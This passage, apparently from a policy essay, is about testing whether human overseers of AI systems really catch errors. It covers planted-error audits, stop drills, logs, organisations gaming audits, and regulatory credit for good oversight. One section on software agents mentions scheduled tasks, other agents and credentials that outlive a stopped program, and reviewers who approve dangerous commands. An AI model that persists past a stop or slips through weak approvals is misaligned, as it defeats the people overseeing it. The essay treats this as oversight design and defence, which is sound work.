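Most of these items can't replace one another. For example, unlimited authority is no use to a reviewer who has only two seconds to decide. Reversibility is a partial exception, because a reviewer can safely take longer if the office can fully repair the damage the next day.

The checklist leaves out self-control and good intentions because an inspector can't observe them. Employers influence both through workloads and penalties, though, and tests with planted errors would expose many of the people who lack them. A named person also has to be responsible for oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of its two designated overseers would be clearly responsible.

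The table below compares the checklist with five existing legal tests. "Implied" means the test assumes the item but sets no standard for it.

| Item | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | California privacy rules | FDA exclusion | Pentagon's supervised weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Yes | Implied | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| Time | Not named | Not named | Not named | Considered | Yes, before unacceptable damage |
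| Information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the definition |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a health professional | Separate training duty |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied |
| Freedom from penalty | "Support" only | No | No | No | No |
| Reversibility | Partly | No | No | No | Partly, by limiting damage |

None of the five expressly protects a reviewer who disagrees with the system. The AI Act's entry on information also has a gap because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, the Act's list of what overseers must be able to do covers the system's output but not its input. The fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool was in its input.

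### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can tick off items on a checklist, such as a stop button and a training course, or researchers can watch overseers at work and count how many faulty outputs they correct. A checklist takes little effort but may only establish that the override exists. Testing measures whether the override works, but it takes expertise, and the results may not carry over to another office.

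An auditor should look for missing items first, because a single one is enough to refuse credit. If nothing is missing, only a test can show that the reviewer corrects errors.

Airports have run such tests for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Because real threats are so rare, screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback and become less inclined to report a threat. The software makes threats appear more often and records each screener's responses. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require this system, and a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

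In its non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In AESIA's example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could become a real one. That precaution is sensible for an insulin pump, AESIA's other example, but staff who know they are in a test will probably check more carefully than usual. A benefits office could instead plant fictional claimants in the ordinary queue and block any resulting letters or payment changes. Reviewers would then work at their normal speed, and no real claimant would lose money.

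The office also needs to plant cases in which the system is right. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks.

Human review of predictions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, is harder to test. Testers can still plant a fault in the evidence, such as another person's conviction in the prisoner's file, and see whether staff find it. This measures whether staff notice bad data, but not whether they can improve on a forecast made from good data.

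### Evidence for the other items

A short time per decision can disqualify an override. Cigna's doctors, for example, could not have reviewed a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Spending longer is little evidence of a proper review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, or checked the wrong thing, as many of the programmers in the coding-agent experiment did. Regulators could set a minimum time for each type of case by timing competent people who have to find the relevant evidence.

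An organisation can use past software faults to test whether its staff correct wrong outputs. If it discovers that its software was faulty for six months, it can count how many of the wrong outputs staff had corrected before anyone knew about the fault. Staff can't have prepared for this test, but it covers only faults that somebody eventually found. Independently checking a random sample of the cases staff accepted would help to find others.

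Stop drills test both the means of stopping a system and the time it takes. An inspector orders a stop without warning and records how long the system takes to reach a safe state. AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a means of immediate deactivation and a plan for keeping the service going. The drill should therefore continue until staff have restored the service by other means, since a manager who can't pay anyone without the software will hesitate to stop it.

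Logs should record what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did, as AESIA recommends. An inspector also needs the grounds the system displayed and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report afterwards. Polish job centres had that problem because caseworkers had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the computer. An office can remove the imbalance by asking for a one-line reason whichever way the reviewer decides. If that takes too long, it can ask only in a random sample of cases.

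An inspector can check authority by following a sample of overrides to see whether each one changed the payment, prescription or booking. To check freedom from penalty, the inspector can compare the pay, appraisals and disciplinary records of people who often override with those of colleagues doing similar work. Interviews are also important because the records won't show informal pressure, such as a manager's remark in a corridor.

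Qualifications are weak evidence of competence. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians who used AI to diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made while using it.

### Gaming and the cost of testing

An organisation that stands to gain from a good result may choose easy errors, warn staff about the test, or put its best reviewers on shift that day. The regulator should therefore choose the errors itself and spread them over ordinary working days. It should also change them often, because staff will learn to recognise a fictional claimant who always has the same address. Langer and colleagues identify a related danger, that vague standards let an organisation justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

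As a rough example, suppose an office has 20 caseworkers who each review 40 flagged cases a day, including one planted case. Over 20 working days, they would review 16,000 cases, of which 400 would be planted. At ten minutes each, the planted cases would take about 67 hours, or 2.5 per cent of total review time, plus the time needed to write them.

If 300 of those cases contain errors and the caseworkers catch 240, the estimate is 80 per cent, and the true figure is probably between 75 and 84 per cent. That is precise enough to judge the office but not an individual caseworker, who would have seen only 15 errors. Someone who caught 12 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 55 to 93 per cent, so an employer should be slow to punish anyone for one month's poor result.

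Small organisations would find this much harder, since a firm with one reviewer might need over a year to collect the same number of cases. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertain and expensive testing could discourage small businesses from using AI. This is a strong objection to making the tests compulsory for everyone. It is weaker if the tests are required only for lighter duties, because a small firm could skip them and follow the ordinary rules.

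### The checklist applied to three systems

Human override of the benefit-screening tool could meet these conditions when the decision is whether to refuse a claim. A caseworker can decline to act on a flag, consult documents that don't come from the model, and take time to decide. Whether she has competence, authority and protection from targets would depend on the office, and planting test claimants could help show how well she uses them. But if the tool pauses payments automatically, override fails on time and reversibility, because the claimant may miss the rent before anyone opens the file. An agency could therefore get credit for its control over refusals but not over pauses. It could fix part of the problem by continuing payment until a person has reviewed the case.

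For the ship's gun, the difficult requirement is time. If a missile crosses the last 1,500 metres at 300 metres a second, the crew has five seconds to notice a mistake, decide and stop the gun, which leaves little time to investigate. The crew has a better opportunity earlier, when the captain decides whether to switch on automatic mode with civilian aircraft nearby.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a weapon through such earlier decisions, provided the commander really understands what the weapon can and can't do. The Navy could test this with simulated tracks, some of them airliners, and count wrongful shots and missiles the crew let through. Any credit should depend on the captain's decisions as well as the stop switch.

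A software agent may act too quickly for a person to approve every action, and some of its actions may be irreversible, so a supervisor who steps in afterwards would be too late. At 600 actions an hour, a reviewer has six seconds for each. If 594 of those actions are edits to a copy of some files, which the user can discard, and six are payments or emails to customers, the organisation can require approval for those six alone. The reviewer then has an average of ten minutes for each.

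This depends on sorting the actions correctly, because an edit to a harmless-looking settings file could make a private database public an hour later. The organisation should therefore practise restoring its files, and its stop drills should check for scheduled tasks, other agents and passwords that remain active after the main program stops. It also has to test the approvals, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer than 14 per cent of planted dangerous commands. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that developers may have to build in limits before deployment.

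### No credit, automatic exit or earned credit

A rule that gives no credit for human override sets an organisation's duties by the system's risk and also requires it to provide an override. The AI Act mostly works this way, as does Kandikatla and Radeljić's framework. An organisation can't avoid testing by hiring a reviewer, and the regulator can classify the system without first measuring the reviewer's performance. But an organisation that spends heavily on good reviewers has the same duties as one that does the minimum.

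AESIA's guide advises that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding its checks and governance need to be. If that is right, there is some case for lighter checks where oversight is better, although AESIA doesn't propose any.

Under automatic exit, a set of rules doesn't apply to a system or decision that has a human reviewer. Data protection law has treated decisions that aren't solely automated this way. The approach is easy to administer when the test is formal, but an organisation gains a lot by just passing the test and nothing more by doing better. Wagner would close part of the gap by applying the rules for full automation to quasi-automation as well. Adam-Prassl (2026) goes further in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concluding that the right in Article 22 has failed in all its aims, from accurate decisions to individual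 dignity, and that the law can no longer rely on humans in the loop alone.

A third design would keep the system in its category but give the organisation limited credit if its reviewers passed the tests, and withdraw that credit if their performance fell. The organisation might face an outside audit every two years instead of every year, or a shorter wait for approval. It would still have to test the software, keep logs, tell people about the system and hear their appeals, because reviewers can't replace those protections.

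The credit would have to expire because oversight decays, as Bauer describes, so last year's result may overstate how well this year's staff perform. Langer and colleagues ask whether an organisation should repeat its tests after software updates or staff changes. A workable rule would end the credit after a year, or sooner if the model changed substantially, many reviewers left or reviewers' caseloads rose above the level in the test. Airport screening is a precedent for acting on a monthly score, although a screener who falls short gets more training, whereas an organisation that fell short would return to its full duties.

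Whether this design reduces harm depends on what the company would otherwise have done. In the earlier model of residual harm, a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and does 5 units of harm per output without an override. Good reviewers who correct 80 per cent of its errors and wrongly reject 0.5 per cent of correct outputs would reduce that to about 1.48. If the credit led the company to take less care and the error rate rose to 6 per cent, the figure would be 1.67. The credit would therefore reduce harm from 5 to 1.67 if the company would not have employed good reviewers without it, but increase harm from 1.48 to 1.67 if the company would have employed them anyway or the law could effectively compel it to.

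Bauer's proposed promise to pay must be large enough to compensate the client even though failures are hard to prove, but small enough that the provider can afford it and a court will enforce it. If a job is worth £10,000 and the client could prove a failure only half the time, the provider would have to promise at least £20,000. A court that limited such clauses to the actual loss would not enforce that amount. Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which leaves providers more dependent on their own capital. Such a promise could supplement planted tests, but it would do little for a claimant or bystander who has no contract with the provider.
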